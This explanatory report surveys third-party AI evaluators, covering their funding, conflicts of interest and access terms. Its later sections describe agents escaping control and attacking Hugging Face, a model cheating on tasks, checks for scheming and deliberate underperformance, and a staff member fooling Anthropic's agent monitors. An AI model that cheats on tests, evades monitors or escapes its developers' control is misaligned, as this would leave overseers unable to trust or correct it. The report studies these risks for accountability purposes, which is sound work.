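# Third-party AI evaluation companies: how they are built, how they compete, and whether they add accountability

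## What is a third-party AI evaluation?

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model, or an assessment of how its developer manages risk, by an organisation the developer does not control. Developers are the companies that train and release AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evaluators, the organisations that test models or assess developers' safety practices, include government institutes, nonprofits and businesses. Their money comes from taxpayers, donors or the developers themselves.

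Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks (fixed collections of test questions or tasks). Under this definition, an unchanged model can stop being a frontier model as the state of the art advances.

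The public mostly sees the results of third-party evaluations in leaderboards, which rank models by score, and in system cards, which developers publish with new models to report tests and known risks. The developer decides how much of an outside evaluator's work goes into a system card. Looking at practice up to December 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that some cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms, some did not name them, and many left out the methods. A reader who learns that "external experts tested the model" may therefore have little idea what the experts did, which can vary a good deal.

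### Four products

A capability test measures what a model can do. The evaluator writes a set of tasks, runs the model on them and scores the results. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs many such tests, and its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains how. For open-ended questions, subject experts write a marking scheme, a language model marks the answers against it, and AISI calibrates that automatic marker against scores from human experts. For computer security, AISI gives the model software tools and asks it to find a "flag" somewhere on a target computer. This is simple to score because AISI only has to check whether the model found the flag.

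The evaluation produces a number. A well-known example is the time horizon, published by the evaluator METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it is calculated. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model should succeed about half the time on METR's kind of task when an expert would need two hours. It does not mean that the model can work alone for two hours, or that it would do as well on other kinds of work.

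In red teaming, experts try to make a model misbehave. At AISI, an expert either takes the known steps of a particular crime and tests how far the model will help with each, or starts with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and explores. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, lists long conversations that gradually weaken a model's refusals among the typical techniques. The developer receives a list of successful attacks that is specific enough to act on. AISI points out that red teams usually try each scenario only once and cover less ground than automated tests, so the results don't give a reliable failure rate. A more inventive team might also have found more attacks.

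An evaluator can review a developer's own risk report without using the model. The developer argues in the report that some risk is low, and the evaluator judges the argument. Anthropic wrote one such report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which draws on an unredacted copy, summarizes Anthropic's case, comments on what Anthropic removed for the public version, and assesses the evidence and reasoning. METR thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. METR (2026) had already reviewed a February draft, and published both reviews with an account of how they differ.

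Such a review can be unfavorable to the developer. In May, METR (2026) assessed part of another Anthropic report, which argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low for Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR was assessing the argument, so the risk could still be very low.

An audit checks a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Audits of a kind already exist for ordinary AI products. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the example of the British Standards Institution, which sells tests of algorithms, models and datasets and follows an international standard, ISO/IEC 24027, when measuring bias. The customer gets independent verification that a system performs as intended, by a method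 that another auditor could repeat.

Frontier models have nothing comparable. Brundage and colleagues, who want such audits, say that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. One reason is that there are few standards to audit against. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field lacks technical standards even for capability tests, which makes it difficult to compare different assessors' results.

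These products overlap a little. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits, at the lowest of four proposed levels of assurance. One evaluator may also do several kinds of work, so readers learn little from hearing that it "evaluated" a company unless they know which kind it did. In a June progress report, METR (2026) listed a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, reviews of company risk assessments, and a red-team exercise against a developer's monitoring.

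### What developers want from outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum gives three purposes for outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may re-run the developer's tests, which is most useful when a model has come out just below a danger threshold. According to the Forum, replication often reveals coding errors, biased scoring, or results that change when the prompt is slightly reworded. An assessor may also examine a test's design. Suppose a developer asks a model about laboratory protocols to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A biologist can judge whether those questions test the step that holds attackers back or only general microbiology. METR's reviews of risk reports are also a form of confirmation, and they check the developer's whole chain of reasoning.

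To test robustness, the assessor checks whether the developer's conclusion holds when different methods are used. The Forum's examples are METR's own task suites and the work of Apollo Research, an evaluator that tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Agreement between two different methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same test, because the second run has the same blind spots as the first. Red teaming is also a way to test robustness.

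Supplementation means supplying expertise or staff that the developer lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the developer's own team to run. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims. It looks a lot like ordinary consulting. It may well improve the developer's testing, but it doesn't give outsiders an independent check on the results.

This list comes from developers, and it leaves the timing and depth of an assessment largely to them. AISI, a government body, adds public confidence and the government's own preparedness as reasons. Brundage and colleagues add that a developer racing to release a model has a motive to find it safe, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. On that view, an outsider would be useful even without any expertise the developer lacked, because the outsider has different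 incentives.

### Why a test cannot certify a model as safe

In October 2024, AISI considered the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe.

A safety certificate is difficult mainly because it requires proof that a model lacks dangerous abilities. A model that fails a dangerous task may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the prompt, software tools or extra training that would have brought it out. AISI uses all of these methods but still considers it an open question how close they come to what a motivated attacker could achieve. AISI also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cyber security, so weak results in one area are poor evidence about the others.

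An evaluator may also lack time for the deepest testing before a model's release. AISI's lightest tier of testing is automated and takes one to two weeks from start to report, but AISI describes this tier's accuracy as low. The deepest tier can take several weeks. It includes full red teaming and sometimes uplift studies, which compare people who have a model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

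AISI's statement is two years old, and testing has improved since, but later evidence does not overturn it. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a July briefing in which AISI said that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on how much computing the evaluator uses. A test that uses too little can make a model look less capable than it is. The UK government left certification of AI products out of its 2025 roadmap and judged the market too immature even for certifying the processes that assessors use.

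Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors take on a more modest job. A line in a system card about outside testing could easily mislead readers in the same way.

### A service whose quality buyers cannot see

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it. By contrast, a shopper can judge a shirt before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category of credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, with repairs as a typical example. After a car repair, the driver can see that the car runs again but cannot tell whether it needed the new part.

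*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) distinguishes three things that can go wrong. The expert may do too little (undertreatment), do more than the customer needs (overtreatment), or charge for work that was never done (overcharging). As evidence of such problems, it cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family, who presumably knew better which operations to decline.

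For AI evaluation, undertreatment is the most worrying of the three. Suppose an evaluator runs a shallow test and reports no dangerous capability, the developer releases the model, and a year passes without a disaster. That doesn't show whether the test was good, the model was harmless anyway, or nobody tried to misuse it. When a mechanic does too little, the customer can at least tell, because the car still makes the noise.

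Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show that a market can keep experts honest without outside help when certain conditions hold. One is that customers can verify what the expert did, or that a liability rule protects them from inadequate service. AI evaluations are hard to verify because evaluators have good reasons to keep parts of their methods secret. AISI, for example, does not want to reveal its full testing methodology to the companies whose models it tests. If the published report also omits how much effort the evaluator put in, readers cannot tell whether the testing was cursory.

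AI evaluation differs from car repair because the customer may not want thorough work. A driver suffers when the mechanic does too little, but a developer that commissions an evaluation may be content with a light one, since much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people. The developer also usually knows its model better than the evaluator does, and the public knows least of all. This leaves two problems. A careful developer may struggle to tell a good evaluator from a bad one, and the public has to rely on a service that someone else chose.

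The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's wider AI assurance market in 2024. It put the market's worth at about £1 billion and called the quality of its goods and services "currently unclear". Most of this market has nothing to do with frontier models, but the government is trying to promote the industry, so it has little reason to understate its quality.

### Information, judgement and consequences

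People often justify outside evaluation by saying that it makes developers accountable, a word with a fairly exact meaning in political science. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning a person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

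Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same scheme to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta. The 1215 charter provided for twenty-five elected barons, any four of whom could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress. If he refused, the barons could enforce the charter by arms, so he was obliged to do more than listen.

Bovens therefore treats transparency as necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because facts can be public without any particular body examining them. An evaluator that runs a capability test and reports the score may supply only the first of the three parts. METR goes further in its reviews by judging the developer's reasoning, but any consequences have to come from someone else. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and public audit offices are often in the same position. They can expose waste and recommend changes, but they usually cannot enforce those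 changes and depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister.

Scholars disagree about what consequences accountability requires. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Bovens agrees that consequences must at least be possible, but he counts informal ones, such as a ruined reputation. By his definition, a critical review that embarrasses a developer could be enough if someone whose opinion matters to the developer reads it. *No One to Blame* (2026) similarly counts auditors, courts, regulators and the media as possible forums, which can impose consequences ranging from formal penalties to loss of reputation. In interviews for that study, enforcement emerged as the critical bottleneck.

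*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) says that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. Much evaluation work is too private for these conditions to apply. When an evaluator examines an unreleased model and gives the results only to the developer, nobody outside the company has anything to judge.

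## How are evaluators organised, and who pays them?

Few organisations evaluate frontier models from outside. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, many of which concentrate on particular risks. They also named two government bodies, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These organisations do similar work but have very different funding; donations fund METR, investors and fees fund Irregular, and taxes fund AISI.

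Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that an outside evaluation usually happens because the developer either agrees to let an evaluator in or commissions and pays for the evaluation. In both cases, they say, the developer controls the terms. They work in this field and might gain from rules that gave evaluators more power. But their point is hard to dispute while developers take part voluntarily, because even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs its cooperation.

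### How much of the testing outsiders do

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, matched every evaluation that developers reported in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. That leaves at most about 166 from outside organisations, or a little over two per system card on average.

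The same outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Funding for the outside evaluations comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The study found significantly more concentration than if funders and evaluators had paired up at random, which would still produce some repetition because there are few of both.

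When one evaluator serves several developers, readers can compare rival models on the same test. But a flaw in that evaluator's methods, or the loss of one of its donors, affects several developers' system cards.

The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, an important limit that the researchers acknowledge. If a card doesn't name its outside evaluators, nobody can trace their funding. The study also can't count tests that developers leave out of their cards. These may be internal or external, so the true share of outside work could be higher or lower than the study suggests. Undisclosed payments, however, can only mean that developers fund more of their evaluators than the study found. The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of effort, so a quick automated test may count as much as weeks of red teaming.

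### Nonprofits that live on donations

METR is an American charity. Its reports are free to read, and it has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a large scale, as open-source software. At least one government unit uses Hawk, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

The tax filing summarised in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, 99.7% of it from contributions, and earned nothing from selling services. It spent $8.2 million, about half of it on pay, and ended the year with net assets of $5.4 million, enough for about eight months at that rate of spending. METR has hired more people since. It had about 35 employees by September 2026, according to Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a hostile blog post that takes the number from METR's statements to the press.

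METR's first large-scale funding came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, an American research organisation, including about $17 million for METR. METR also lists among its funders foundations such as Pew and Packard, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy. AISI is also listed, so a government evaluator helps fund a private one. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which it advises on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

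METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it also turns down donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The rule used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. The change removes a conflict of interest, since an employee who owns shares in a developer benefits from a favourable evaluation much as the developer does.

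METR's policy is to reduce its remaining conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in the relevant report. These disclosures help people who read the full report more than those who see only a sentence about METR in a system card.

METR's main cost is staff. Barnes explains that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on the details of how they trained a model, so METR needs researchers who might otherwise work for a developer and has to compete with developers' pay. Fundraising therefore limits hiring to some degree, and hiring is the main limit on how much METR can publish.

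METR does not charge its readers, so it would have to shrink or close if its donors stopped giving. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary on tax filings, shows how suddenly donations can fall. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that tests whether AI safety methods work, reported $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It still spent $2.9 million in 2024 by drawing on its savings. These figures may exaggerate the drop, because a grant meant for several years can be recorded in a single year's accounts. Redwood had $6.5 million in assets left, enough to cover more than two years of spending at the 2024 rate. METR's reserves at the end of 2024 would have run out much sooner.

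A nonprofit can protect itself by finding more donors. FAR.AI, which studies how attackers can make AI systems fail and runs workshops for other researchers, raised more than $30 million from several funders, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. But Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for the whole field, and proposes that developers pay into a common fund.

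### Firms that sell to developers and other companies

Apollo Research used to be a nonprofit project under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that gives smaller projects legal and financial support. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It said that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. Apollo had an outside firm value its intellectual property, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price.

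Apollo now has two lines of business. It evaluates models and does research with frontier developers, and a separate product team builds tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with coding agents. It wants to sell the tools first to companies at the forefront of building or using agents. Apollo could therefore evaluate a developer that also buys its software. If software became Apollo's main source of revenue, a harsh evaluation could cost it much more than an evaluation fee.

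Apollo has tried to guard against this kind of pressure. Philanthropy still pays for part of its governance work and research. Apollo has also reserved two seats on its planned board for "mission directors", who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission above other considerations. The first is the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The board had only three seats when Apollo announced this, so the other two directors could outvote him.

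Six Apollo staff are working inside OpenAI in a four-month pilot. They are assessing the alignment of OpenAI's models during training and internal use, and will write two public reports, according to Apollo Research's *About Apollo*.

Irregular was a commercial company from an earlier stage. It began in 2023 as Pattern Labs (SiliconANGLE, *Irregular raises $80M to set AI security standards for frontier models*, 2025), and it tests and hardens models by simulating attacks on them. In September 2025 it announced $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, named OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, and put its annual revenue in the "millions" (Irregular, 2025).

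Investors who put in $80 million at that level of revenue presumably expect sales to grow many times over. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so Irregular must either sell much more to each of them or find other customers. Until it finds other customers, losing one large developer would hurt it badly. The investors' money means it could afford such a loss for a while, but this independence is temporary because they will eventually want a return.

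In September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay Accenture, a large consultancy, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic also said pooled or government funding would be better. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed independence among its conditions for evaluators, meaning that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

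Accenture is large enough to lose Anthropic as a client without much trouble, whereas a start-up with only a few developers as customers may struggle if it loses one. This makes Accenture look more independent than a small specialist firm. But its evaluators work in a new practice that Accenture set up in partnership with Anthropic, and their jobs may depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture's survival does. Accenture also has less of a track record in testing frontier models than METR or Apollo.

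### SecureBio's mixed income

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does not fit neatly into either group because it works for both developers and governments. Anthropic names it as one of its evaluators. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that it would spend three years developing biological threat evaluations for the European Commission's AI Office, after an earlier award from CAISI. One of its best-known products, the Virology Capabilities Test, helps to show whether a model could enable someone to do dangerous laboratory work with viruses. The AI Safety Fund, through which the developers' industry body pays for research, supported the test, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

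SecureBio's largest visible link to a developer is $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The money is unrelated to testing models. It went to SecureBio's detection arm, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater and nasal swabs, and is meant to cut the time between collecting a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three.

SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes how the organisation keeps the grant separate from its evaluations. The grant can pay only for detection work and does not restrict what any part of SecureBio publishes. The team that evaluates AI models has its own leadership, budget and deliverables. SecureBio also told the foundation that the money would not influence what it says about OpenAI's models.

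These sensible precautions remove the most direct risk, that OpenAI's money pays the salaries of the people who judge its models. But SecureBio as a whole still has an interest in staying on good terms with such a large donor. SecureBio says that a full detection system would need significantly more money than the grant provides. If it hopes to get some of that from the same foundation, an unfavorable evaluation of OpenAI's next model could hurt its chances.

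Mixed income makes an evaluator less vulnerable to losing any single customer. If developers stopped using SecureBio, it would still have the European contract and its donors. METR depends more heavily on donors, and Irregular on the market.

### Benchmark publishers

Organisations such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis publish scores that let people compare models. Universities do this too, for example Stanford with its HELM project. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes the job of evaluation providers as designing benchmarks, publishing scores and retiring outdated evaluations.

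A publisher can test most released models as an ordinary customer, without the special access that METR and Apollo need from developers to study unreleased ones. The publisher's main costs are paying experts to write the tasks and buying the computing needed to run them.

Both costs tend to grow as models improve, because easy tasks no longer distinguish the best models. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. A publisher has to keep producing harder tests, and if it runs out of money or ideas, people lose interest in its scores.

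*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* points out that funders, including venture capitalists and corporate investors, base funding decisions partly on benchmark scores, which gives developers a further reason to optimise for the benchmark. Developers are therefore likely to care a great deal about a publisher's choices even if they pay it nothing. Some publishers, such as the human-rating platform Arena, also sell evaluations to the developers they rank.

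### Government institutes

AISI and CAISI belong to their governments and test models without charging the developers. They don't have to please customers to cover their costs, which are mostly specialist staff and computing. They can't go bankrupt, but their governments can cut their budgets, change their priorities or close them. Developers could also make them much less useful by withholding unreleased models.

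In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) distinguish four ways to develop a new evaluation: the government develops it, the government works with a contractor, an outside group develops it with a grant, or the AI company does it. They propose nine criteria for choosing who should develop an evaluation, and apply them in two steps to find organisations that are capable and suitable.

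The European AI Office makes considerable use of contractors. FAR.AI leads a consortium working for the office, with SecureBio, SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as the other members. The consortium will monitor how AI could widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio will supply existing tests, write new ones where coverage is thin, and compare models' results with those of human experts. METR has a separate contract with the office on loss of control.

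Contracts like these give a regulator expertise that might take it years to build, but they also make governments and developers rely on some of the same people. Anthropic and the European AI Office both use SecureBio and METR. If SecureBio overlooked a dangerous step in making a pathogen, the regulator might overlook it too. A regulator that wants an independent second opinion has to employ some experts itself or hire evaluators that the developers don't use.

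### Dependencies other than fees

An evaluator that refuses payment from developers can still accept free use of their models. METR has received model access and free tokens, the small chunks of text by which developers bill for model use, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It describes the amount of free tokens as "significant" and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Barnes mentions free access as one of METR's conflicting incentives, and adds that several developers provide it for research even when METR isn't evaluating them.

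Gyges thinks METR could resell its tokens for many millions of dollars, if it were willing to, and concludes that its finances are not meaningfully independent of Anthropic's. Tokens are not quite the same as cash, because METR can't pay salaries with them, but they save it from raising money it would otherwise need. If a developer took offence at a report and withdrew the tokens, METR would have to buy the same access with donations or do less research, and it could not buy access to an unreleased model at all.

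Evaluators and developers also draw on the same small pool of people. In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. That rule works in accountancy because the profession is large and a firm can send someone else. Many of the people who understand how frontier models are trained work for developers or have friends who do, so a rule that strict might leave METR with hardly anyone to send.

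People also move between developers, funders and evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) looks at the members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. A METR board member and former chief operating officer was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Past jobs alone don't show which way any bias would run, since people who leave a developer sometimes become its harshest critics.

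The prospect of a future job is more worrying, because the evaluator could lose it by writing a critical report. The Forum has published AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It covers, among other things, pay that depends on the result and when an evaluator should step aside. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers.

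Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator called Andy to illustrate the problem. Andy leaves the AI company he founded with his sister, gives her his shares, and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. The siblings had also asked their father to invest in the company. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with equity to replace what he gave up. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if his report is critical. The story is a caricature, but it shows how an evaluator who owns no shares and takes no fee could still gain a lot from a favourable verdict.

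Finally, evaluators can be tied to AI companies through their donors. According to Gyges, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main source of money for nonprofit work on AI, and its primary funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off, and has also supported SecureBio's detection work.

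Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient, but points out that METR received $10 million from a RAND programme with Coefficient funding. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof. The documented links matter more than this suspicion because they show that some of the money for checking Anthropic comes, through one or two intermediaries, from people who profit when Anthropic does well.

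These donors do not necessarily want lenient evaluations. Someone who gives money to AI safety groups may well want to hear about problems early, and METR, despite its ties, found fault with Anthropic's report on automated research in May. Donors could have a subtler influence, for example on which risks an evaluator studies or which evaluators exist. Readers can't detect this from a finished report, and a ban on evaluators owning shares doesn't cover shares that their donors own. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 allows donors to keep their stakes in AI companies undisclosed, so even a full list of an evaluator's donors may not show readers who has a financial interest in the developer.

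## What access and publication rights do evaluators get?

An evaluator needs a developer's agreement to study an unreleased model or read internal documents, and the terms determine what the evaluator sees and what it may tell the public.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI accepted unusually open terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They let METR study the AI agents they used internally, to find out whether those agents could escape the companies' control. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

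METR had more direct access and more editorial independence in this project than in its earlier work with developers. The companies could still withhold information at several stages, and some of those limits affect how much readers can rely on the conclusion.

### The agreement

Developers take part voluntarily, so an engagement starts with a negotiation. METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped it structure the project and negotiate the agreements. METR has also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic under agreements to keep what it learns confidential.

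For the Frontier Risk Report, each company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote each company a private report before that approval, so a company could have withdrawn because it disliked METR's assessment. Readers can't tell whether any did, and the report's conclusion covers only the four companies that stayed, which may have had less to hide.

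In a different engagement, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, but it let METR say publicly throughout that the review was under way. This small permission was valuable because, if Anthropic had used its veto, people would have noticed that a review they had heard about never appeared.

METR also has to keep some information from its own staff. It uses six confidentiality levels and gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see what the model writes. Staff learn not to confirm even that they lack access to a model, since that helps a listener work out who has it. These rules protect the developer but also stop colleagues from checking the work. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report in 2025, only a small team could see the material at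 first, though METR was later able to share information about it with the rest of its core staff.

### The model

For a test before release, the developer supplies a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at some point in its training, which may not be the version the public gets. When METR tested OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. OpenAI confirmed on 11 November that the newer one was final. The next day, it warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR based its main findings on results from after the warning, so the bug should not have distorted them. But it had only about two days to produce the first draft, and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

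Released models refuse many dangerous requests, and evaluators can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. If a developer supplies only the version with safety filters, a low score may reflect the filters, which would make it poor evidence of what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing the filters. For its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and also a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails.

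Tests of new releases leave out the period when developers use a model internally before selling it, and a rogue deployment could start during that time. In its forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models for 60 days. To cover this period of internal use, METR requested and received each company's most capable internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, but an outsider would struggle to check that a company had not withheld a stronger one.

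### The time allowed

METR had two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March 2026, when the model was already public. METR acknowledged that its confidence that the risk was very low depended partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. A review done after release can use such evidence, but it comes too late to help the developer decide whether to release the model.

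The assessment for the Frontier Risk Report ran from 16 February to 16 March, and METR published the report on 19 May. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months, so its reassuring finding was already becoming outdated at publication. It tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Investigators had much less time after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal security tests in July. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated for six days. According to TechSpot, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. That is far too much for three people to read in six days. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, analyse transcripts, and warned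 that they could not rule out that it had lied.

The investigators' narrow scope also excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's response. Readers can learn a good deal from their 91-page report about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings or how much of its own network it lost control of afterwards.

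### Reasoning, documents and staff

Developers don't always share a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many frontier models write out before they answer. This text can show that a model suspects a test or is planning to cheat. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They had the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5, so they could judge GPT-5 only by its actions and other output. A developer may also give some evaluators more access than others. METR's Lucas Sato lists "longer reasoning trace extracts" among the redactions from METR's GPT-5 evaluation, so OpenAI had shown METR at least some of the reasoning.

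All four companies gave METR access to their models' raw reasoning for the Frontier Risk Report. METR had this access for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max but examined the reasoning in only 81 runs. It found no sign that the model was underperforming on purpose, but said the sample was too small for confident conclusions.

Running a model doesn't reveal how the developer trained it, so METR sends developers an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its analysis relies on and asks them to confirm each one. For example, a developer may have to confirm that it did not penalise the model for writing down thoughts about deception, since a model trained that way might keep deceiving but stop writing about it. METR could not verify OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and assumed they were true.

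Such answers can be wrong even when a developer cooperates. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) recounts that Anthropic first reported a negligible amount of training pressure on its model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. If METR had simply accepted the checklist, the mistake would probably have remained.

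METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal chat, but by the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. One interview is a weak check, particularly when each team at the company knows only part of how a model was made.

The deepest access is to the developer's own systems. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks posing as a misbehaving AI and attacking some of the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. METR says the employee disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that also covered the notes and brainstorming behind the attack would have caught the employee almost at once. METR concluded that current models, which have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, would find the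 monitors very hard to beat.

This exercise informed the Frontier Risk Report, but METR had not done a similar one at the other three companies. It relied more on those companies' descriptions of their monitoring, which were unlikely to include weaknesses the companies had not yet found. An employee of METR and one from Redwood have since spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

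An evaluator with little inside access has little other evidence to use when its own test fails. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's tasks than any public model METR had tested with the same software. Its 50% time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR trusted neither number, but still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

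### The private report and redactions

The evaluator and developer usually exchange drafts before publication, which can improve the developer's work. After METR sent Anthropic its first review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic revised the report and METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones. In the 2025 review, the number of significant criticisms fell from six to three between an earlier draft and the final version.

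A developer has had a chance to correct its mistakes before the final review, so people who read only that review may think its first attempt was better than it was. METR avoided this problem with Opus 4.6 by publishing the earlier review as well as the final one.

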